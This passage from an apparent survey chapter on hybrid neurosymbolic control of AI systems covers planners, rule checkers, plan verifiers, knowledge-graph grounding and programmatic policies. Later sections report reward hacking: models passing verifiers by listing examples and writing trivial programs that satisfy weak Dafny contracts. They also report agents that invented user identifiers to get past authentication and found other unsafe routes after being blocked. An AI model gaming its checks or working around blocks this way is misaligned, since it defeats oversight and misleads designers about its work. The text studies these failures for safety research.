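Asking a modern vision-language model whether an image contains a pedestrian avoids that gap, because the model already connects the word with pictures. The 2025 overview considers this plausible but cites studies from that year in which such models missed some basic visual concepts, so their labels added noise to training. It also cites work by Stein and colleagues in which language models, asked to produce both the symbols and a program for a task, achieved high accuracy with badly grounded symbols. Models have improved since then,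 and the error rates may now be much lower. But Marra and colleagues' concern doesn't depend on the error rate alone, because a hybrid that borrows its concepts from a model also inherits any mismatch between the model's meaning and the designer's. For example, a model might leave cyclists out of "pedestrian" when the designer meant to include them.

A designer can check for this with far fewer labels than training would need. The most useful test images are those where things the system is likely to confuse do not occur together, such as a person crossing at a green light, a red light over an empty road, or a cyclist pushing a bicycle.

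## Experiments with planners and rule checkers around learned models

A language model can translate an English request into the symbols a planner uses. Researchers have compared this arrangement, and others in which a model proposes and explicit code decides, with models working alone. Most of these experiments measure capability, but they are also relevant to control because the planner or checker needs a goal, and the language model often writes it.

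### Translating a request for a planner

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, connected GPT-4 to a classical planner, a modern program of the same kind as STRIPS. The planner reads PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which divides a task into two files. A domain file describes the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The system works in four steps:

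1. A human expert writes the domain file once for each kind of task. For blocks, it might say that the robot can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.
2. GPT-4 receives the user's request in English, together with one worked example of a translation, and writes the problem file.
3. The planner searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

The expert therefore writes the rules, and the language model writes the goal based on what the user said. Liu and colleagues tested the system on 20 problems from each of seven kinds of task. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 an example plan and asked it to write the plans itself.

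| Task | GPT-4 alone, correct plans | GPT-4 with planner, correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

Across all seven, the planner raised the success rate from 17% to 69%. It didn't help when GPT-4 had no example translation to follow, because the problem files GPT-4 wrote were unusable. Even with the example, most failures came from faulty problem files. In the floor-painting tasks, GPT-4 left out some connections between tiles, so no plan could reach the goal.

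### A mistake the planner can't detect

A missing connection at least makes the search fail, which tells the user that something is wrong. Other errors leave no trace. In one of Liu and colleagues' problems, five blocks stand in a tower, and the user wants b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. The correct goal is:

```
(and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5) (on b4 b1))
```

If the model reverses the first condition and writes (on b2 b1), the goal requires both b2 and b4 to sit directly on b1. The rules forbid this, so the planner reports no solution. If the model instead reverses the second condition and writes (on b5 b3), every condition can be met, so the planner returns a valid seven-move plan, the shortest possible for that goal. The robot finishes with b5 on b3, the opposite of what the user asked for.

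The planner can't detect this error because it receives only the two files, which are consistent with each other, and never the English request. A person could easily catch the error by reading a goal line with three conditions, but would find it harder with three hundred.

Newer models translate much better, but a formal proof still can't show that a translation is correct. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), agents separately translated a programming task's description and its tests into the formal language Lean, and Lean's kernel then checked proofs that the two translations contradicted each other. When the researchers audited 60 of these proofs by hand, they judged 52 faithful to the original task. The other eight proofs were valid, but the statements they proved were mistranslations. Because a mistranslation can itself create the contradiction the system looks for, this sample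 doesn't give a general error rate for translation.

### Proposing plans until the critics accept one

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that translation was too small a job for a language model. Their LLM-Modulo design has the model guess whole plans, which explicit critics then test:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
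2. The model or ordinary code rewrites the plan in whatever form each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test correctness. One of them is VAL, a program that works through a PDDL plan action by action and confirms that it reaches the goal. Soft critics judge things like style, and may themselves be language models.
4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the error messages into a new prompt and the model tries again.
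5. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

A language model helps draft the action rules, and domain experts approve them once per domain. Users fill in gaps in the specification once per problem. Nobody guides the model between attempts, because anyone who steered it towards the answer would be doing some of the planning.

With VAL as the critic, success at rearranging blocks reached 82% within 15 rounds. For comparison, Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 block problems in one attempt. The loop reached only about 10% on a version of the task with disguised names, because a critic can reject bad plans but the model still has to produce a good one.

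The critic also has to be separate from the model. GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring puzzles when it checked its own solutions than when the researchers took its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison on four scheduling benchmarks, in which each model got either one attempt or up to ten rounds with critics.

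| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel plans | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own grading code, so the models got feedback from the same code that scored them. They also got up to nine more attempts than the baseline. In ordinary use, somebody would have to write the critics. That may not be a great obstacle, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that, after small repairs, worked as well as the originals.

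A system like this returns only plans that its critics accept. On the travel task, GPT-4o with critics failed on about three requests in four, but it could report that it had no acceptable plan. GPT-4o alone returned a wrong plan more than nine times in ten. A designer who cares about control may value the ability to report failure more than the higher score.

An accepted plan has passed only the tests that the critics run. In the third task, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides a format check looks for clashes of time and place. A plan to meet nobody would pass that check. Because the critic enforces only the constraints, pursuit of the aim depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

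### Current models on the same kind of test

The capability results above are out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including blocks and floor tiles. Some of the block problems had hundreds of blocks. The language models received PDDL files and had no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

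| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings for names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

On floor tiles, where GPT-4 had failed with or without a planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of 45 problems and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 21. Scorpion Maidu still solved many more problems than Gemini in some other domains, such as directing planetary rovers, where it solved 31 and Gemini solved 16. It also ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

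Renaming everything, as McDermott once proposed for GOAL and UNDERSTAND, makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with the new names. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a familiar domain despite them, but it did nearly as well in the four domains that it never identified.

So the claim in Kambhampati and colleagues' title no longer holds, and designers have less reason to add a planner just to make a system more capable. They still have reason to add a checker, because a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be valid. Corrêa and colleagues passed every plan through VAL for that reason. Their experiment began with correct goals in PDDL, so it didn't test whether the models could work out the right goal from a person's request.

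### The Tower of Hanoi study

In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University compared a hybrid system against a learned robot controller on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A simulated arm had to move a stack of blocks from the left platform to the right, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

The learned controller was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an English command directly into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block games. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing blocks, none of which showed a full game. A solver inferred the rules for legal moves from those demonstrations and human labels, and small networks learned the movements. At test time, the user specified the starting and goal states, a classical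 planner chose the moves, and the networks carried them out.

Duggan and colleagues also trained a second version of π0 to follow one instruction at a time and gave it a correct plan, step by step.

| | Hybrid | π0, told only to play | π0, given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
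| Training time | 34 minutes | 40.4 hours | 39.7 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements, such as missing a block and then missing it again, and the last column shows that the lack of a plan wasn't the main problem. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, the hybrid would finish 0.99^7, or 93%, of its games and the ordinary π0 would finish 0.87^7, or 38%. The measured figures were 95% and 34%, so better handling of the blocks could account for nearly all of the three-block gap, without any advantage in planning.

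The four-block game reveals more about control than the three-block game. Its first move takes the top block to the middle platform, while the three-block game starts with a move to the right. π0 went right, even in the version that had just received an instruction to use the middle. That version completed the step only when it happened to drop the block while passing over the middle platform. The instruction was correct and used wording from the training data, but it did not determine what the arm did. In the hybrid, the goal state determined the plan, and the plan determined each movement.

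Marcus cites these results as evidence that the hybrid generalises far better, and on this puzzle it did. But the study tested only one model of this type, and it doesn't show that finding the moves required a symbolic planner. GPT-5 produced the best possible plan 84% of the time when asked to plan from pictures of the start and the goal, and an invalid plan the other 16%.

### From a puzzle to a household

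The Tower of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well because it has simple rules, an exactly defined finished state and few legal arrangements (27 for three blocks on three platforms, 81 for four). Someone who asks a robot to tidy a kitchen has no such finished state in mind, and the job may involve objects that the robot's detector can't name and actions that nobody has modelled. The Tufts result is good evidence for using the hybrid approach in jobs with fixed procedures, such as industrial assembly, which Duggan and colleagues suggest. It can't show whether designers could specify the goal of an open-ended task, because the puzzle's goal was already exactly defined.

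Household simulations are somewhat more realistic than puzzles. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the facts relevant to a task and writes the planning problem, which symbolic search then solves. Success rates ranged from 94.5% to 99.5% in one simulated home and from 90.3% to 97.8% in another, well above those of models that chose their actions directly. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) also reports that symbolic search did much better than direct planning by vision-language models, on tasks that include a simulated kitchen. So hybrids can remain more capable outside puzzles, but a model still writes the goal, which can contain the same silent errors as in LLM+P.

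*NS-VLA* (2026) added an explicit sequence of plan stages to a learned controller on a physical robot arm. The success rate rose from 40% to 60% in 100 trials of short picking, moving and placing tasks.

### Rules that block an agent's actions

Designers who leave an agent's goal in the prompt can still write rules about what the agent may do on the way. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for such rules. This one protects a household from spills:

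```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Before the robot pours anything, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the target isn't listed, the robot stops. A rule can also have the software ask the user for permission, prompt the model to reconsider, or carry out a preset action. Each check takes a few milliseconds.

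Wang and colleagues gave a simulated household robot dangerous instructions in ten categories. The robot completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without rules, but none once 12 hand-written rules were added. The rules also reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

False alarms were more common with an agent that writes and runs code. The rules flagged 333 programs for a person to inspect, and the researchers let 58 run because they were harmless. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law. In all these tests, people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle hazards that nobody had thought of.

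Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were worse. Its household rules were right about 96% of the time when they flagged an action as unsafe, but they missed 29% of unsafe actions. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, and one rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

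People can also correct rules after deployment. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses records that people have marked safe or unsafe to find where a rule goes wrong, then proposes readable edits, so the people who mark the records decide much of what the rules mean. Within a few rounds, its rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 out of 1 for code and 0.93 for household agents.

Rules of this kind work poorly outside the setting they were written for. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a learned monitor as an alternative, found that AgentSpec rules caught essentially every attack that led to a forbidden action in their own setting, but almost none in other settings. A list of permitted targets based on one model's normal behaviour also blocked 50% to 90% of harmless runs by two other models in a workplace chat application.

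### Checking the plan before the first action

An agent that can't take a forbidden action may look for another way to get the same result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after being blocked. It concludes that stopping unsafe actions one at a time doesn't ensure the whole task ends safely. Unlike the shields computed from a safety game, most of these monitors check only one or a few steps ahead.

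*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan first. A language model drafts formal rules from a company's written policy, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. For an airline, one rule requires the agent to confirm that the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. Another requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same booking, so the agent can't make one up.

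For each request, the agent writes its plan as a small program with explicit branches. A verifier checks that every path through the program obeys the rules and that no path gets stuck. If the plan fails this check, the agent receives the error and tries again. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted way to continue.

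On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria's agents broke no rules, while the best rival method reached 93% compliance. The perfect score is close to guaranteed by design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the test measures. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. Agents with simpler monitors often had no good way to continue after the monitor blocked an action.

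The verified rules come from the company's policy, while the customer's goal appears only in the conversation. Suppose a customer asks to cancel one of two bookings and the model picks the other. If both qualify for cancellation and the model runs every required check on the one it picked, the plan passes verification, the monitor allows each step, and the airline cancels the wrong trip.

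## Experiments that change the written knowledge or program and observe the behaviour

If a written part governs a system, editing it should change what the system does. Knowledge graphs make this easy to test because they store each fact as a separate triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, population, 2,047,602). A researcher can replace the number, ask a language model how many people live in Paris, and see which number it gives.

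### How a graph reaches a language model

The usual method is retrieval, in which software finds the triples about the entities in a question and pastes them into the prompt as text. The model can use them, ignore them or mix them with what it learned in training.

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained models to query the knowledge graph in the middle of a sentence. When the model is about to state a fact, it outputs a marker for the relation, such as "population", and then the subject. Software pauses the model, looks up the triple and inserts the object into the text, so the model doesn't write the value itself. The model then continues from there.

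Constrained decoding instead limits what the model can write. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, first list every path of up to two links that starts from an entity in the question. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. While it writes its reasoning path w for a question q, the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a factor C:

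Score of w = Π P(w_i | q, w_1 … w_i−1) · C(w_i | w_1 … w_i−1)

C is 1 if the text so far, including the new token, is the beginning of a listed path, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by zero makes a forbidden output impossible, as in the exact layers that enforce logical rules. Here, the forbidden outputs are links missing from the graph.

One test question asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, the model wrote that he was born in Tampa and then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. With it, the model could write only the birthplace in the graph, which was Mobile. On a set of harder questions, removing the constraint barely changed accuracy, but the share of correct answers that came with a path that existed in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning produced it.

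The constraint applies only to the path, after which the model writes its answer freely. For a question about a man's wife, the path ran from the man to his child and then to the child's other parent, whom the model named as the wife. The answer was correct and both links were in the graph, but they don't show that the parents were married.

### Changing the facts

Crespin and colleagues ran the editing test on 400 entities, from obscure to famous. They replaced all the facts about each one with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population, location and area. They then asked 1,072 questions whose answers depended on the altered graph.

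KARLA gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time without retraining, compared with 87.3% for the same base model with the altered triples in its prompt. For the most famous quarter of the entities, the figures were 95.6% for KARLA and 77.8% for the prompted model. Text in a prompt was least reliable where the model had probably learned the old fact best. KARLA's remaining errors came mainly from looking up the wrong relation or entity. Training the new facts into a model's weights took hundreds of update steps.

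The graph made these small models much more capable. On questions about obscure entities, a version with 4 billion parameters answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 23.4% for the base model alone. The models became somewhat worse at writing ordinary text without lookups.

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions. In one condition, he replaced the triples for each question with those for an unrelated question. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 1.

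| Facts in the prompt | Told to use only those facts | Free to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

Scores in the second row fall mostly because the correct facts are missing, since the unrelated triples rarely contradict anything. Comparing 0.231 with 0.299 comes closer to measuring how much wrong material suppresses what a model has learned, but the prompts for those two conditions were worded differently. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with irrelevant facts than with none.

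The bottom row is more informative about control. With no facts available, an instruction to use only the provided facts cut the score from 0.299 to 0.035, so the models largely followed it even though they could have answered many of the questions without the facts. A graph's influence on the answer therefore depends partly on English instructions elsewhere in the prompt.

### When the graph is wrong

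A designer who wants accurate answers doesn't always want the model to follow the graph. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a benchmark that asks the same question with the graph right, with the crucial link missing, with that link wrong, and with right and wrong links together. On questions that a model could answer correctly without a graph, supplying a wrong graph cut accuracy to 8.2% for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and 12.0% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. However, Llama gave a wrong answer in only 19.9% of cases and declined to answer in most of the others.

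A method called AdaCAD amplifies the influence of supplied text when that text shifts the model's predictions a lot. On the same questions it raised Llama's wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7%. It also got the best score of any method on Llama when the graph was right. Pham Van and Tran explain why a fixed policy on whom to believe runs into this trade-off. Count 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and let π be the share of supplied graphs that are right. The expected score is then

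S(π) = π · S(graph right) + (1 − π) · S(graph wrong)

This is a straight line, and the policy that does best when most graphs are right will generally not do best when most are wrong. The paper's system asks the user for π. The model first writes notes on what it recalls about the supplied facts, a small network estimates how reliable each note is, and a selector weighs the notes against the graph. With the notes, accuracy on the wrong graphs rose from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. The gains disappeared on subjects the models knew little about.

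A setting like π gives the designer useful control over facts, but it makes no sense for requirements, such as a bank's rule against discrimination, because past records can't refute them. A system that reads facts and requirements from the same graph therefore needs each entry labelled as one or the other.

### What a graph can hold of a goal

Permissions, simple norms and delivery orders all fit easily into triples, for example (Ana, may approve, refunds), (packing zone, closed to, robots) and (parcel 17, destination, bay 4). A triple has no effect until another part of the system acts on it. The refund permission is binding if a program checks it before releasing any money, but it is only advice if software pastes it into a prompt.

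Triples are awkward for expressing conditions and worse for expressing trade-offs. The rule "No robot may be in the packing zone while a person is there" has to apply to every robot, person and moment, so it needs a rule language such as answer set programming. Deciding how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk requires ranking outcomes. A graph can store the numbers for such a ranking, but something else has to calculate with them.

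Lookup methods designed for facts can also mishandle norms. When KARLA finds no matching triple, the model completes the sentence from memory. Crespin and colleagues trained it to do this by making 10% of lookups fail. This is sensible for a missing birthplace, but a missing permission should usually be treated as a refusal. If several triples match, KARLA inserts one at random, which works for a sentence about one of a singer's awards. But if a medical graph listed three drugs that a patient must avoid, the model would receive only one of them. KARLA can handle new people and new values without further training, but it needs training to handle a new relation such as "may approve".

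Easy editing is also a security risk, because anyone who can write to the graph gains whatever control it provides. Canedo points out that the models gave no sign of having received wrong triples, and that a change to the graph leaves no suspicious instruction in the prompt. His experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't measure how severe the risk is.

### Replacing a network with a program

A designer can go further and replace the network that chooses the actions. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated racing car:

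1. The designer writes a sketch, a grammar that limits what the program may look like. Here it allowed if-then branches between simple controllers of a kind common in industry, with the conditions and numbers left blank.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to drive.
3. Software searches the programs that fit the sketch for one that acts as much like the network as possible.
4. The program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the program got into. The search then repeats with these extra examples until the reward stops improving.

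Rewritten in plainer notation, the program that controls acceleration is:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
otherwise: target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − rpm)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

Here rpm is engine speed on the simulator's scale. If rpm holds steady at 0.40, a reader can calculate that the program outputs about 0.16 on the centre line and 0 elsewhere. The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors.

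The program was also slower than the network. On an easy track it took 61.56 seconds per lap, compared with 54.27 for the network, or 13% longer. On a harder track it took 158.87 seconds, compared with 109.66, or 45% longer. But the programs finished all four unfamiliar tracks that Verma and colleagues tested them on, while the networks crashed on every one.

Later researchers took results like these as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs had coped only because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave less weight to speed. Of the networks that learned to complete their training track, between 69% and 100% also finished each of the unfamiliar tracks. But many networks never learned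 the training track. Only 13 of 30 succeeded on the easy one and 4 of 15 on the hard one. In a set of grid puzzles, a simple network that received the same sparse observations as the programs, plus its own last action, got perfect scores on four of five tasks after the grid grew to 100 by 100. Designers may still want programs because they can read them, but the case that programs generalise better is weaker than it looked in 2018.

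The loss in performance depends heavily on the task. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies (decision trees, linear formulas and much smaller networks) to imitate expert networks. The small policies almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks. They fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games, even though the Atari versions supplied the positions of objects instead of raw pixels.

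### Whether people can use the code

Verma and colleagues called their programs human-readable by construction but didn't test this on people. Kohler and colleagues used running time and file size as stand-ins for readability, since studies with people are expensive. A small file is probably easier to read than a large one, but neither measure shows whether a reader can predict what the car will do at the next bend. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that a policy written as a program is interpretable only if it is short enough for a person to simulate. Their method removes parts of a decision tree, reruns the policy and keeps a cut only if a test finds that performance hasn't become meaningfully worse.

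In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), participants worked with an AI teammate over four rounds, and some could modify its decision tree. Teams with an AI they couldn't read could outperform teams with one they could. Participants who could modify the tree had some advantage over those who could only read it, and people already familiar with decision trees scored higher. Editable programs may therefore give control mainly to people who know how to edit them.

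The racing program also doesn't refer to finishing a lap, although a designer would want it to. An engineer can lower 0.44 and know that the target engine speed will fall, but has to run the car to learn whether it still gets round the track. The program makes the behaviour explicit, but the goal remains in the reward used to train the network and select the program.

### Rewards and world models as code

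A designer could therefore put the reward itself in readable code, and a language model can draft that code from a request in English. The racing reward is a fair example of how much a reader could learn from such a draft:

β · V · cos θ − V · |sin θ| − V · |d|

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. Every term in the reward contains V. When the car points straight along the track (θ = 0), the reward is V · (β − |d|), so going faster increases the reward only while the car is less than β from the centre line. Rajabpour and colleagues changed β from 1 to 0.5, which halved the width of the strip where going faster increases the reward.

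All of that is visible in the formula, but the researchers had to train and test the networks to discover how they would drive. Those trained with β at 1 crashed on new tracks. With β at 0.5, many failed to learn even their training track, but most of those that did learn it could also complete new ones. Changing β has no effect on a network that has finished training.

A language model can also write a world model for a planner to use in its search. A world model is a program that predicts what each action will do. The STRIPS table of actions was a small one that people wrote by hand. Edits to a world model take effect in the next plan without retraining, which is an advantage over editing a reward. But a world model only predicts consequences and doesn't specify which ones to pursue, so the planner still needs a separate goal.

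### Training a new rule into a network

The remaining option is to keep the network and retrain it to satisfy an edited rule. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* describes such an experiment by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They first gave the network some symbols to reason about. For each of several concepts, including stripes and the horse family, they collected 150 example images and an equal number of counterexamples, and trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the network's internal activity. They could then query the network in logic:

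∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

In words, any striped member of the horse family is a zebra. Over 3,000 images the formula had a degree of truth of 0.98. The network accordingly classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. Suppose a user disagrees. They can add a rule that a striped member of the horse family that isn't black and white is not a zebra:

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

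Before retraining, this rule had a degree of truth of 0.09. After five further iterations of training, it had risen to 0.94, and the network's score for "zebra" on the quagga picture had fallen to 0.08. The network still scored that picture 0.97 for "horse family with stripes", so it had not satisfied the rule trivially by no longer detecting the stripes.

The edit therefore quickly changed the behaviour in the intended direction. But the rule, like semantic loss, acts only through training, and the score of 0.94 falls short of 1. If the score is a plain average over images, it could mean that every image satisfies the rule to a degree of 0.94, or that 94 images in 100 satisfy it completely and six violate it completely, which are very different outcomes for a safety rule. The rule may also have unintended consequences, since an ordinary zebra in a sepia photograph isn't black and white either.

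Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also summarise separate fairness experiments from earlier work, which used three real datasets to predict income, credit risk and repeat offending. Adding fairness constraints to the training loss improved the measures of fairness while preserving the models' performance, though the summary gives no figures. As written, the constraint requires equivalent predictions for every pair of a man and a woman in matching risk classes. If the system combines the cases by averaging, as the paper suggests it might, the two groups' predictions need only be equal on average. A lender's network could then refuse 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men in the same risk class, even though each refused woman would be treated differently from the 80 men it accepted.

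## Experiments in which models learn to satisfy the checker and not the designer

Models can find loopholes like the one in the averaged fairness rule during training, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes RLVR as a main way to improve the reasoning of language models. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The designer's intention affects training only through what the program accepts.

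### Three kinds of loophole

Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a checker compares each candidate program with a formal specification. A bad candidate can pass the check in three ways.

- The specification is too weak. If it requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.
- The formal statement doesn't match the intention. A designer who types ≥ instead of ≤ has asked for decreasing order, and the checker will accept programs that sort the wrong way.
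- The checker has a fault and accepts a program that breaks a correct specification. A bug in the kernel of a proof assistant would have this effect.

Better checking software fixes only faults in the checker. A flawless checker would still accept the empty list, because it meets the specification.

### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a weak specification. They gave language models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a short general rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A real rule is:

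```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
```

In words, a train goes east if it has a red car. This answer only repeats the examples:

```
eastbound(train0).
westbound(train1).
```

An ordinary checker runs the answer on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct directions. It doesn't test whether the answer states the underlying pattern, which the prompt asked for, so a rule and a list both pass. Some lists were harder to spot because they looked like rules. GPT-5, for instance, wrote that a train goes east if it has any one of a list of named cars.

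To tell rules from lists, Helff and colleagues tested each answer again on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed but colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after this change, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

| Model | Real rules, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 puzzles |
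|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Over all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. It also found many more real rules at higher effort. All the models together produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano produced about three-quarters of the total, while GPT-5 produced only four shortcuts.

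Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models they class as trained without it produced any shortcuts, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. But two of the three Olmo models, which are open and were trained with RLVR, also produced none. The third had more of the same kind of training as one of the other two, and produced 13 shortcuts.

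Helff and colleagues got firmer evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, the model's scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original puzzles kept rising while its score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With a checker that renamed the objects, the gap stayed near zero.

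This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the checker was the only difference between them, so it very probably caused the gap. The renaming test can still miss some rules that only list the trains. A long rule that described every eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would pass both versions. The near-zero gap therefore shows that the model stopped relying on names, but not that it always found a general pattern.

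### Weak contracts for programs

A formal proof covers every input, so it might seem a safer reward than a handful of examples. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, tested this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each Dafny task has a contract, with "requires" clauses that state what must be true before the program runs and "ensures" clauses that state what must be true afterwards. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract.

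Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks and tested it on 265 others. A program scored 1 if it compiled and the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or switched off verification also scored 0. The average reward on the test tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to a peak of 58.1%. Because this average includes partial credit, between 53% and 58% of programs passed verification at the peak.

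When Tan read some of the accepted programs, many turned out to be very short. One task, called Cowbell Packing, had this contract and this accepted solution:

```
ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The contract required only that the answer not be negative, so zero was always acceptable. In another task, about the area of a farm, the contract itself included a function that calculated the answer:

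```
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Tan counts both programs as specification hacking, but they matter to a designer in different ways. The cowbell program gives wrong answers, while the farm program gives right ones and is at fault only because the model learned nothing about calculating areas. Tan also found a milder pattern, in which the model settled on templates that compiled but failed verification, because those earned the 0.1 reward.

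Unlike the coin-game agent, which pursued something other than its written reward, Tan's model did what its written reward specified. In terms of the four questions, the written goal determined what the system did, but the designer had failed to write down the right goal.

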